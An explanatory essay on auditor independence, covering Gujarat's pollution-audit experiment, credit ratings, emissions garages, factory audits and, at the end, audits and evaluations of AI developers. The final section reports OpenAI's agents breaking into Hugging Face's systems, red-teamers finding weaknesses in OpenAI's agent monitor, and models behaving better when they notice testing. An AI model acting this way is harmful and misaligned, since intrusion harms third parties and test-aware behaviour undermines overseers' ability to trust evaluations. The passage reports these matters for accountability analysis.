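The lottery decided only whether a plant received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test the parts separately, and that some parts would probably fail alone. If the plant still chose the auditor, audit firms could still win business by being lenient, even with occasional back-checks. If the plant couldn't choose the auditor but could bargain over the fee, it might push the fee below the cost of taking samples. An auditor who received a high fee and faced no back-checks could keep the money and invent the readings.

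Reported pollution in the new system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. However, they also reassigned auditors at that point and showed them how their first-year readings scored. Unfamiliar auditors, or auditors learning that their readings really were being scored, could account for part of the jump.

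There is also tentative evidence that back-checks alone made auditors more accurate. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at other such plants. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the firms seem to have responded to the risk of exposure.

The higher fee was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. The researchers estimate that a proper audit cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the usual practice under the old system, while the fee was only 21,000 higher. Even with the bonus, an auditor who did the work and earned the top fee would keep 52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 rupees, while one who invented the readings and received the lowest fee would keep 35,000. An auditor who thought only about that year's money would still have cheated. Auditors may therefore have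 feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, although the researchers had announced neither penalty.

### After the experiment

According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the experiment, the GPCB approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and adopted the new rules on 23 January 2015. Under these rules, auditors are randomly assigned and paid a predetermined fee, and academic auditors carry out rechecks. 3ie's description doesn't mention an accuracy bonus.

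Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants in Gujarat, so officials have no say in who audits whom. J-PAL notes that the plants pay a fixed amount for the audit, so polluters are paying again but still don't choose their auditors. Random assignment continued for some years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a compliance company's notice of an official order, shows the regulator preparing to allot auditors by lottery for 2020–21.

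It is harder to establish whether the audits have stayed accurate. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reviewed 26 of them from 2017–18 and 2018–19 for a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The report's chapter *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the regulator's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 audits calculated the total amount of pollution a plant released, and five of those totals were wrong. In every case examined, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, although a separate limit applies at night. The regulator had not followed up with the auditors about the missing data or the noise tests.

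These failings look more like carelessness than concealment. The chapter doesn't report whether the mismatched samples made plants look cleaner, and honest readings taken on different days can differ. The review also covered power stations, refineries and other large sites, while most plants in the experiment were textile factories. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether auditors were more truthful than before 2015.

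The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was making poor use of the audits. The number of consents it had issued rose from 21,010 in 2008 to 73,527 in 2020, but its authorised staff fell from 728 in early 2018 to 513 in 2021, and 105 of those posts were vacant. The audit reports were not public, so nobody outside could follow up on what the regulator missed. If plants come to expect that nobody will act on an honest report, they have no reason to clean up.

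India's national government has since adopted part of the idea. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment and bar auditors from checking their own work or accepting gifts from the auditee. But the rules also let auditors carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company responsible for the site. Companies can therefore hire auditors to check their own compliance, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains. An auditor could then depend on a company for private work while hoping to be randomly assigned to audit it, much as an accounting firm may hope to sell consulting to a company it audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that gaps in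 the rules on authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Was the old system too easy a target?

gulzar05 (2015), a policy blog, called the old Gujarat system a straw man. The author doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than those whom polluters choose and pay, and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings.

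The objection is partly unfair, because auditees in many industries normally hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where they didn't, and thought that checks on auditors were often fairly weak elsewhere too. But where investors can sue accounting firms and inspectors review their files, the same arrangement would probably produce fewer false reports, leaving less for a reform to correct. Evidence from markets with better-known auditors is therefore useful, even though nobody randomly assigned who paid the auditors.

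### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. As with an audit, investors rely on the agency's opinion but can't easily check it. The large American agencies once earned their money by selling ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds.

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which followed for corporate bonds in 1974. For a few years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's switch. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

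Using Moody's as a benchmark helps to rule out other causes, because a recession or a change in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings. The increase also occurred only for bonds that would bring higher fees or were of lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. This evidence bears more directly on payment than the Gujarat experiment does, because S&P changed who paid without introducing back-checks or random assignment.

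The higher ratings may still have been accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, because investors complain more about losing money on a highly rated bond than about missing a good opportunity. Issuers might also have given S&P more information when they were the ones paying. Neither possibility readily explains why ratings rose only for the bonds on which S&P had the strongest conflict of interest.

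Before the financial crisis of 2008, the conflict was sharpest in securities built from mortgages and other loans. A bank that assembled such a security could consult several agencies and pay for the ratings it liked, the bond market's version of opinion shopping. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz (2009) found that portions of these securities rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those rated by several. This would be expected if banks had left out other agencies' ratings because they would have been lower. Securities with a single rating may also have been simpler or riskier in ways that nobody had noticed.

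Shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is sincere, but agencies also seem to have skewed their judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that handled the business of issuing ratings, and the gap predicted later downgrades. They also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

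In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which issuers had to pay upfront. An issuer could then no longer avoid the fee by dropping a rating it disliked. But issuers still chose the agency and could take their next security to a different one.

### Leniency as a way to compete for drivers

Many American states license private garages to run the emissions tests that cars must pass. Drivers choose and pay the garage, and almost all of them want a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

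Drivers may seek out a garage known for lenient emissions tests, so the prospect of other customers can encourage leniency, whereas DeAngelo saw an auditor's other clients as a protection against it. An honest test benefits the people who breathe the air, who are not the garage's customers.

The results also show that fixing the price is risky when firms can still choose their auditor. New York limited what garages could charge, and a garage that can't offer a lower price can still compete by offering an easier test. Bennett and colleagues expected competition to encourage misconduct most in such conditions. Gujarat's flat fee did not carry this risk because plants could not switch auditors.

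The study is observational, and garages with many rivals may serve drivers who look after their cars better. But that would not easily explain why those garages also lost more of the customers whose cars they failed.

In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Michael Toffel (2013) examined what else the garages sold. Selling other services could, in principle, make a garage stricter or more lenient. A garage that does repairs might fail a sound car to create work, or pass a polluting one to keep a customer who will come back for tyres and oil. They found that inspectors with more opportunity to sell other services to the same drivers tended to be more lenient. The evidence on accounting firms that sell consulting is more mixed, perhaps because those firms have more to lose if someone discovers a false report.

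### Would assigned auditors know enough?

A plant that chooses its own auditor can pick one who understands its machinery, whereas a lottery assigns auditors regardless of whether the plant makes dyes or pharmaceuticals. This mattered little in Gujarat because the auditors measured a standard list of pollutants at standard points, which a capable auditor could do on a first visit. Italy's experience with mandatory changes of audit firm suggests that a yearly lottery could do real harm in the auditing of company accounts.

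The assigning body can limit the loss by assigning only auditors qualified for that kind of site and keeping them there longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about the client is expensive. In the earlier invented example, where a first audit costs 730 and each later one 500, a five-year assignment lowers the average cost per audit to (730 + 4 × 500) ÷ 5 = 546.

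A longer assignment also gives the auditor and the plant's manager time to build the trust that side deals depend on. A fixed end date limits this risk, as long as the plant has no influence over what the auditor does next.

### Would a fixed fee make auditors lazy?

An auditor who receives the same fee for a careful audit as for a careless one has a reason to be careless, and an assigned auditor doesn't even need to satisfy the plant. In Gujarat, inventing the readings could save the auditor about 26,000 rupees. If one audit in five were back-checked, and back-checks always exposed invented readings, the auditor would have a financial reason to do the work properly only if they expected getting caught to cost them more than 130,000 rupees (26,000 ÷ 0.2), nearly three times the fee. The loss might have to be larger in practice, because a plant's emissions can change in the ten days between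 the two visits, which makes back-checks less conclusive.

However, an auditor who cheats at every plant is much more likely to be caught than one who cheats once. If each of ten plants has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that none is back-checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. An assigning body that looks at an auditor's whole record can therefore catch habitual fabrication with fairly few visits.

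The threat of exclusion works only if the fee leaves the auditor a profit after the cost of an honest audit. This profit, called a quasi-rent, can threaten independence in company audits because the auditee can take it away. Under central assignment, only the assigning body can take it away, so the quasi-rent encourages honest reporting as long as that body wants accurate reports and checks them.

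A regulator may have its own reasons to prefer clean reports, such as having too few staff to deal with violations. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), in another Indian state, decided to choose auditors at random for medium-risk industries and pay them itself, while charging larger plants an annual audit fee of 25,000 rupees. Plants that submitted an audit became exempt from the board's routine inspections. This arrangement removes the plant's power over the auditor, but it also leaves the board without regular independent measurements to check the auditor's work against. Unless the board repeats some of the audits, it may be unable to tell whether an auditor visited the plant at all.

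## What do factory audits show about repeat visits and in-house auditors?

The Gujarat regulator stopped the polluting plants from choosing their own auditors. In global supply chains, the company that buys a factory's goods often already chooses the auditor, and it may send its own staff. Two large studies of factory audits compare what different auditors recorded when the buyer was mostly in charge.

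### Why a buyer may want bad news

The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed 1,100 factory workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) notes that most of the scrutiny afterwards fell on the global retailers whose suppliers had used the building. Many of those retailers agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on making their Bangladeshi suppliers' factories safer. A factory may keep its orders by hiding a hazard such as a locked exit, but the retailer may later face bad publicity because it was never told.

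Large buyers try to manage this risk with codes of conduct, which set minimum standards for matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety. Every US company in the Fortune 500 has adopted one, and many buyers send auditors to check that suppliers comply.

A buyer in this position needs an accurate audit. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard.

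The buyer also needs to be able to act on what it learns. Palmarozzo finds that suppliers are more likely to correct violations if they sell a larger share of their output to the buyer that audits them and if that buyer has more alternative suppliers.

### When the same auditor comes back

Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest supply-chain audit companies, which they agreed not to name. They studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Garment factories made up the largest known group. Auditors used a common list, marked each item as a violation or not, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

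In about 15 per cent of the audits, the team included someone who had audited the same factory before. These teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

The first of two innocent explanations is that returning auditors might happen to visit better factories. To account for this, Short and colleagues used factory fixed effects, which compare each factory only with itself at other times. Suppose one factory usually has ten violations and another has three. If returning auditors mostly visit the second, a simple average will make them look lenient. Fixed effects instead show whether they record fewer than ten at the first factory and fewer than three at the second.

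The second explanation is that factories improve. A returning auditor can't appear at a factory's first audit, so returning auditors tend to arrive after managers have had time to fix things. Auditors found 0.9 fewer violations at the average factory's second audit than at its first, 2.2 fewer at its third and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Short and colleagues therefore also adjusted for whether an audit was the factory's first, second, third and so on. The remaining gap of 0.3 is the difference between returning and new auditors at the same stage of a factory's history.

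The adjustment assumes that factories improve at a similar pace whoever visits them. It would fail if the audit company tended to send the same auditors back to factories that were improving unusually fast. Its managers said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, criteria that give no reason to expect such a pattern.

Short and colleagues could not tell why returning auditors recorded less. The auditor may have grown friendly with the manager or taken a bribe. An honest auditor may also keep checking the places where problems turned up last time and neglect the rest of the building. Audit companies still have a reason to send the same person again. Several of their managers said that someone who already knows the building and its staff can finish sooner, which makes the audit cheaper.

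Unlike experience of a particular factory, general auditing experience was associated with more recorded violations. The number rose with the years a team's most senior member had worked for the audit company, but the increase shrank each year and, on the published estimates, stopped at about nine years. Each extra training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two courses roughly matched the increase from avoiding a returning auditor. All-female teams recorded 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 per cent more. *How Auditor Working Conditions Limit Supply Chain Transparency*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, likewise argues that better training and protection for auditors lead to more honest and thorough reports.

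### When the supplier pays

The same records show who paid for each audit. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations (5.9 instead of 6.5) when the payer was the supplier, or an agent or other intermediary with interests close to the supplier's, than when it was the buyer.

This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment does, because the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. According to the interviews, buyers did not decide who paid based on how cooperative a supplier was or how many violations it had. Suppliers may have chosen the auditor in some audits for outside certificates such as SA8000, but the result held when Short and colleagues excluded the 751 audits that followed an outside organisation's procedures.

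The effect is modest compared with the changes in Gujarat, where the plants had both chosen and paid their auditors. An auditor paid by the factory has much less reason to please it if the auditor's next job depends on the buyer.

### A retailer's own auditors

That study used audits from only one outside company, so it can't show whether a buyer would do better with its own staff. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, examined that question using data from a retailer they call RetailBrand. Palmarozzo's 2023 dissertation gives the full analysis, which covers 11,099 audits of 3,289 factories between 2007 and 2017. The retailer's employees carried out 28 per cent of the audits and outside firms did the rest. RetailBrand chose and paid for them all, and the auditors used a common list of about 90 items.

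Palmarozzo counted only new violations, leaving out old ones that the factory had not yet fixed. An auditor can copy those from the last report without having to find them.

The retailer tended to send its own employees to the worst factories, so a plain average would have been misleading. Previous audits had found an average of 8.1 new violations at the factories its employees later visited, compared with 5.2 at those the outside firms visited. They had given the lowest of four ratings to 17 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second.

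Palmarozzo therefore matched audits by employees with audits by outside firms in the same country and year, at the same point in the factory's sequence of audits, with the same scope and the same amount of warning. The previous audits also had to have given the same rating and found a similar number of new violations. Employee audits without a match were left out. A hypothetical match would be two unannounced audits in India in 2014, each the factory's third, and each following an audit that gave a middling rating and found about five new violations.

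In the matched audits, the retailer's employees recorded 57 per cent more new violations than the outside firms. The outside firms averaged 4.3, and the employees averaged 2.2 more. Employees also recorded 54 per cent more new violations that the retailer classed as major, so the difference was not limited to trivial ones.

### How firm is the 57 per cent?

Matching discarded more than four-fifths of the audits, leaving 2,056. Palmarozzo also compared audits of the same factory with each other, so the main estimate uses only the 490 factories with at least two matched audits, 1,241 audits in total. Two other methods that used all 2,056 audits gave similar results.

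Palmarozzo also says that the results for the full set of audits, and for a count that includes old violations, are very similar in size to the main result. But the percentages in the appendix are much lower: about 20 per cent more new violations in the full set, and about 23 per cent more violations of all kinds in the matched audits.

When old violations were included, the matched audits recorded an average of 9.7 violations, so the 23 per cent difference is still about two extra violations per audit. The percentage is smaller because the same gap is measured against a larger total.

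The 20 per cent figure reflects a smaller gap, of 0.9 violations. One possible reason is that employees often arrived soon after a bad audit, when the factory had just received a long list of its faults and fewer new ones remained to be found. Matching factories on their previous result removes this disadvantage, but the matched factories may also be unusual in some way that favours the retailer's employees. Cautiously, the plausible range might be 20 to 57 per cent, and even at the low end the employees report more violations.

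Matching can only make audits alike in ways that the records cover. If the retailer's schedulers heard a rumour of child labour and sent in-house auditors to investigate, those auditors would find more violations without being better at auditing. Palmarozzo's interviews with schedulers found no sign of this, but they can't rule it out. The data also didn't include auditors' training or professional qualifications, so the in-house auditors may have found more violations because they were more skilled rather than more closely supervised.

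*In-house versus Third-Party Audits* (Ibanez, Palmarozzo and colleagues, 2024) revisits the question, but it has not had the scrutiny a published journal article would have received. In 2025, Harvard Business School's list of publications still showed what appears to be the same study as a working paper, last dated August 2024.

### Using both kinds of auditor in one market

Employing auditors in every country would be expensive and may be unnecessary. In concurrent sourcing, a buyer uses both in-house and outside auditors in the same market, but only one kind for each audit. Palmarozzo counted a country as concurrently sourced in a given year if the retailer's employees carried out between 10 and 90 per cent of the audits there.

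When a country moved from using only outside auditors to a mixture of outside and in-house auditors, the outside auditors recorded 21 per cent more new violations at the same factories, an increase from about 2.9 to 3.7 per audit. The increase was 19 to 26 per cent under other definitions of a mixture, which ranged from an in-house share of 1–99 per cent to one of 25–75 per cent.

An outside firm has several reasons to work harder once the retailer has its own auditors nearby. These auditors can revisit a factory to check the firm's work, they give the retailer a standard for comparison, and they could take over more of the audits if the firm does poor work. The first reason fits the tentative evidence from Gujarat that back-checks alone made auditors more accurate.

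Most of the benefit of a small in-house team might therefore come from audits done by other auditors. Suppose a retailer with 100 factories sends its own auditors to 10 of them. If the estimates hold for this retailer, auditors at the other 90 factories will record 90 × 0.8 = 72 more violations than before, and the in-house auditors will add about 10 × (0.8 + 2.2) = 30. These figures are rough because both estimates are averages and the effect may be weaker where in-house auditors are scarce.

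The retailer told the researchers that it brought its own auditors into these countries because its orders there had grown enough to justify the expense. Growing orders could themselves cause violations, for example if factories make their staff work illegal overtime to meet them. Palmarozzo adjusted for the share of each factory's output that went to the retailer and found no link between changes in that share and new violations, which is some evidence against this explanation. But growing orders could put pressure on a factory even if the retailer's share of its output stayed the same.

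### Changing the person or changing the firm

RetailBrand used several firms, so its records let researchers separate the effect of a familiar auditor from that of a familiar firm. The table compares each arrangement with sending a different lead auditor from the firm that did the last audit. The retailer's own audit team counts as a firm here.

| Who carries out the audit | Difference in new violations per audit |
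|---|---|
| The same lead auditor as last time | 1.5 fewer |
| A different lead auditor from the same firm | Baseline |
| Another firm that has audited the factory before | 0.7 more |
| A firm that has never audited the factory | 1.3 more |

The dissertation's text gives the increase across all changes of firm as 20 per cent, but its tables imply about 29 per cent, or 1.1 violations. The 20 per cent figure seems to be the estimate for the retailer's own auditors, taken by mistake from the same column.

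Palmarozzo found that auditors reported 1.1 to 2.5 fewer new violations when the same lead auditor returned, depending on which audits the analysis included. In the full set, the reduction was about 30 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent that Short and colleagues found. The two figures measure different things, because Short and colleagues counted any team member who had visited the factory earlier in the study period, while Palmarozzo looked at the person who led the previous audit. That person has also already listed the obvious violations, so there are fewer new ones left to find. When Palmarozzo counted old violations as well, the reduction was about 11 per cent.

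Changing firms was also associated with about 11 per cent more violations in total. A new firm might make an old problem look new by recording it under a different heading, but that alone wouldn't raise the total.

The effect of changing firms may help explain why familiar auditors record less. A new lead auditor from the same firm has no friendship with the factory's manager but still records less than an auditor from another firm. Palmarozzo suggests that colleagues share training and habits, so they search the same parts of the building and overlook the same things. If so, familiar auditors record less partly because they notice less, and replacing the individual only partly solves the problem. A manager could also have an understanding with the whole firm, but that is harder to sustain when the retailer chooses who comes next.

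Factory audits show no sign of the drop in quality that followed compulsory changes of audit firm in Italy. One likely reason is that a new auditor can check a fire exit on the first day but may need years to understand a company's accounts.

Familiarity with a site is more useful when the auditor can't see it. In another part of her dissertation, Palmarozzo studied about 35,000 audits of management systems, the procedures an organisation follows to control matters such as quality and safety. Auditors recorded 25 per cent fewer violations in remote audits than in on-site ones. Teams whose members had visited the site more often tended to record fewer violations, as in the factory studies, but their counts fell less when they worked remotely. They may have known what to ask about when they couldn't look around.

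### Does a longer list mean a better audit?

Both studies treat more recorded violations as a sign of a better audit. In a factory with eight violations, an outside auditor might correctly record four, while the buyer's own auditor records six. If all six are real, the share of violations reported to the buyer rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but if two are false, the buyer's auditor has found no more real violations than the outsider and has given the factory two pointless tasks.

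Neither study can rule out over-reporting, because nobody repeated the factory audits as engineering colleges repeated audits in Gujarat. A retailer's in-house auditors might list extra violations to justify their jobs. Auditors new to a factory might cite something that an auditor familiar with it knows is harmless. Research on government inspectors, cited by Short and colleagues, describes inexperienced inspectors as going by the book and recording every violation because they can't yet judge which ones are dangerous.

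Some results make over-reporting less likely to be the main explanation. The retailer's employees recorded more major violations, which a factory has good reason to dispute. RetailBrand's auditors also recorded between 0.5 and 1.0 more new violations when they arrived unannounced, as one would expect if they were recording real conditions that managers tidy up before announced visits. In her work on management systems, Palmarozzo argues that false violations should be rare because auditors must discuss their findings with the site and let it produce evidence. This safeguard works better for a missing document than for a worker's account of being shouted at.

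Factories may also reveal different things to different auditors. A manager might hide more from an outside firm, for fear that it will talk to the factory's other customers, or more from the retailer's own auditors, because they work alongside the people who place the orders. Palmarozzo could not test either possibility.

Neither study assigned auditors at random. A buyer could resolve much of the uncertainty by randomly choosing which factories its own auditors visit and having a second team repeat some of the audits without knowing the first results.

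### Buyers who would rather not know

RetailBrand was willing to open ten years of audit records to researchers, so it may care more than most buyers about what its auditors find. Palmarozzo expects in-house auditors to do better only if their employer wants the truth. If it doesn't, competition between auditors would also make them more lenient, as it did among New York's emissions garages, because the buyer would favour the most lenient. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* lists competition as one of the conditions under which outside auditors tend to be more lenient.

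A buyer may prefer not to learn about a danger in a factory, because ignoring a known danger can hurt its reputation more than not having known. Suppose a factory's locked exit carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the buyer 200,000. Without an audit, the expected cost is 10,000. If the buyer learns about the exit, it can move its orders elsewhere at a cost of 15,000, or do nothing and risk a scandal that would now cost 600,000, because journalists would discover that it knew. Doing nothing would then have an expected cost of 30,000. The buyer's expected cost is therefore lowest if it never learns about the exit, but that leaves the workers in danger.

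Such a buyer might still commission audits to satisfy its critics. According to the summary of the 2024 working paper listed by Harvard Business School, many global buyers now rely less on their own auditors and more on outside firms, which offer greater credibility and flexibility and may cost less. Outside firms can offer these advantages without finding more problems than in-house auditors do. But the shift doesn't prove that buyers would rather not know about problems, since a buyer that wants the truth must also keep to a budget and persuade sceptical outsiders.

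The law can make ignorance more expensive for a buyer. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) reports that the United Nations asked companies to conduct "due diligence" on their suppliers' respect for human rights. Many national regulators followed, and some required companies to monitor their supply chains and disclose what they do. Suppose the law in the example adds a penalty of 200,000 if a scandal reveals that the buyer never looked. The expected cost of ignorance rises to 20,000, so the buyer would now rather find out and pay 15,000 to move its orders.

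The effect depends on what a buyer must do to show that it checked the factory. If any clean audit report protects the buyer from the penalty, it spends least by commissioning an audit that misses the exit, which brings the expected cost back down to 10,000 plus the auditor's fee. A due-diligence law that accepts audit reports without testing their accuracy could therefore increase demand for lenient auditors.

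## Who audits frontier AI developers now, and on what terms?

Companies that sell AI systems can also use an audit report to answer their critics. HireVue's software assesses job applicants from video interviews and games. In January 2021 the company had more than 700 customers and faced complaints about its claim to learn something useful from applicants' faces. It announced that it would stop analysing faces and issued a press release quoting an outside audit as concluding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

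ORCAA, a firm founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue's software. According to VentureBeat, ORCAA's report contained no analysis of the software's code or training data. ORCAA had instead asked HireVue's staff, its customers and people who had taken the tests what harm the software might do. The audit covered only ready-made assessments of applicants early in their careers. HireVue had decided to phase out facial analysis before the audit. Anyone who wanted to read the eight-page report had to sign a legal agreement first.

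Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit to get favourable press, which HireVue's chief executive denied. O'Neil agreed with Engler on the wider point, writing that firms like hers risked becoming corrupt and needed leverage from lawsuits or regulators. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, said that an algorithm audit was then whatever the chosen auditor offered. An accurate report on a narrow question could therefore be mistaken for a general assurance, especially when the auditee controlled who read it.

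### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City defines such audits in law. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It disqualifies auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

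Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing result could publish nothing, and outsiders could not tell it from an employer with no such tool.

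In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this was a second check, but it tested whether companies had met the law's requirements rather than whether the published audits were accurate.

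### Testing a model and auditing a company

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, ask outsiders to do several jobs. In a model evaluation, the assessor gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure capabilities such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. An audit of safety practices examines the company itself, including its claims and procedures and the evidence for both.

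Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with a cyberattack 100 times and the model refuses 98 times. This test measures how the model behaves. A company could pass it and still fail an audit of the company itself, which would examine whether it released the same version that the evaluator tested, who can switch off the safeguards, and what staff did about the two failures.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, classifies outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Others test the developer's safety claims using methods the assessor chooses. In a third group, the assessor supplies expertise or labour the developer lacks, which the forum acknowledges is less about evaluating the developer's claims. The forum also warns that people who review documents see how a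 safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it performs under stress.

METR, a non-profit organisation that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. In October and November, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report. METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and had found several new weaknesses.

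An AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result, a problem that financial auditors do not face. Factory managers also tidy up before announced visits, but factory auditors can arrive unannounced, whereas OpenAI's Dan Selsam has warned that researchers are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Even an honest evaluator's clean result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

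### An auditor that takes no fee

The auditors in Gujarat and the accountants at Enron earned their income from fees, but METR takes no money from AI companies. It depends on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, although the new commitments may cover several years of work.

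METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its rules used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it would accept donations from these employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She listed these donations among METR's conflicting incentives.

The best-known test of this arrangement followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examine its internal records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based their findings on six days at OpenAI's premises. They reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. They also stated that they took no payment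 from OpenAI for the assessment, in line with METR's standard policy.

The assessors were independent but had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered two days on site and then invited the team back twice. The team had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The assessment did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. In DeAngelo's terms, refusing a fee protects the chance that an assessor will report a problem but does not make the assessor more likely to find one.

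### What an unpaid evaluator can still lose

An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access to the developer. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they let it work with unreleased models and use their computing power for free. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR discloses such ties because it can't easily avoid them, given how few people have the necessary skills.

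The reporting condition from the theory of repeat business also applies when an evaluator depends on a developer for access rather than fees. Suppose that a damaging report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to shut the evaluator out, and that a hidden finding has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed. A self-interested evaluator will then report the finding only if exposure would harm it more than ten times as much as losing access would. Unlike a large accounting firm, an evaluator has only a handful of frontier developers to work with, so most of what it stands to lose from exposure must be its donors' support.

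For METR the bond could be large. If exposure would cost it as much as the $71 million in commitments, honesty pays as long as access to one developer is worth less than $7.1 million. If the chance of exposure is only 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about $1.4 million. These percentages are invented, and the calculation probably overstates the donors' influence. Some donors presumably give because METR can see things that other researchers can't, so they would have less reason to give if a developer shut it out.

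Donors may also push auditors the other way, toward alarming findings. People who give because they fear a loss of control over AI might be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. Auditors can partly guard against this by publishing their methods and evidence, so that other researchers can check whether the alarm is justified.

There is some second-hand testimony that evaluators hold back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, but she named nobody. OpenAI did choose METR for further work in November 2026, after METR had published its report on Hugging Face and the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. METR is a prominent evaluator and this was a time of intense public attention, so a small, little-known group that criticized a company would be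 easier to drop.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilot assessments

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to do some of their assessment work inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had already pledged to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication, but the terms differ by assessor.

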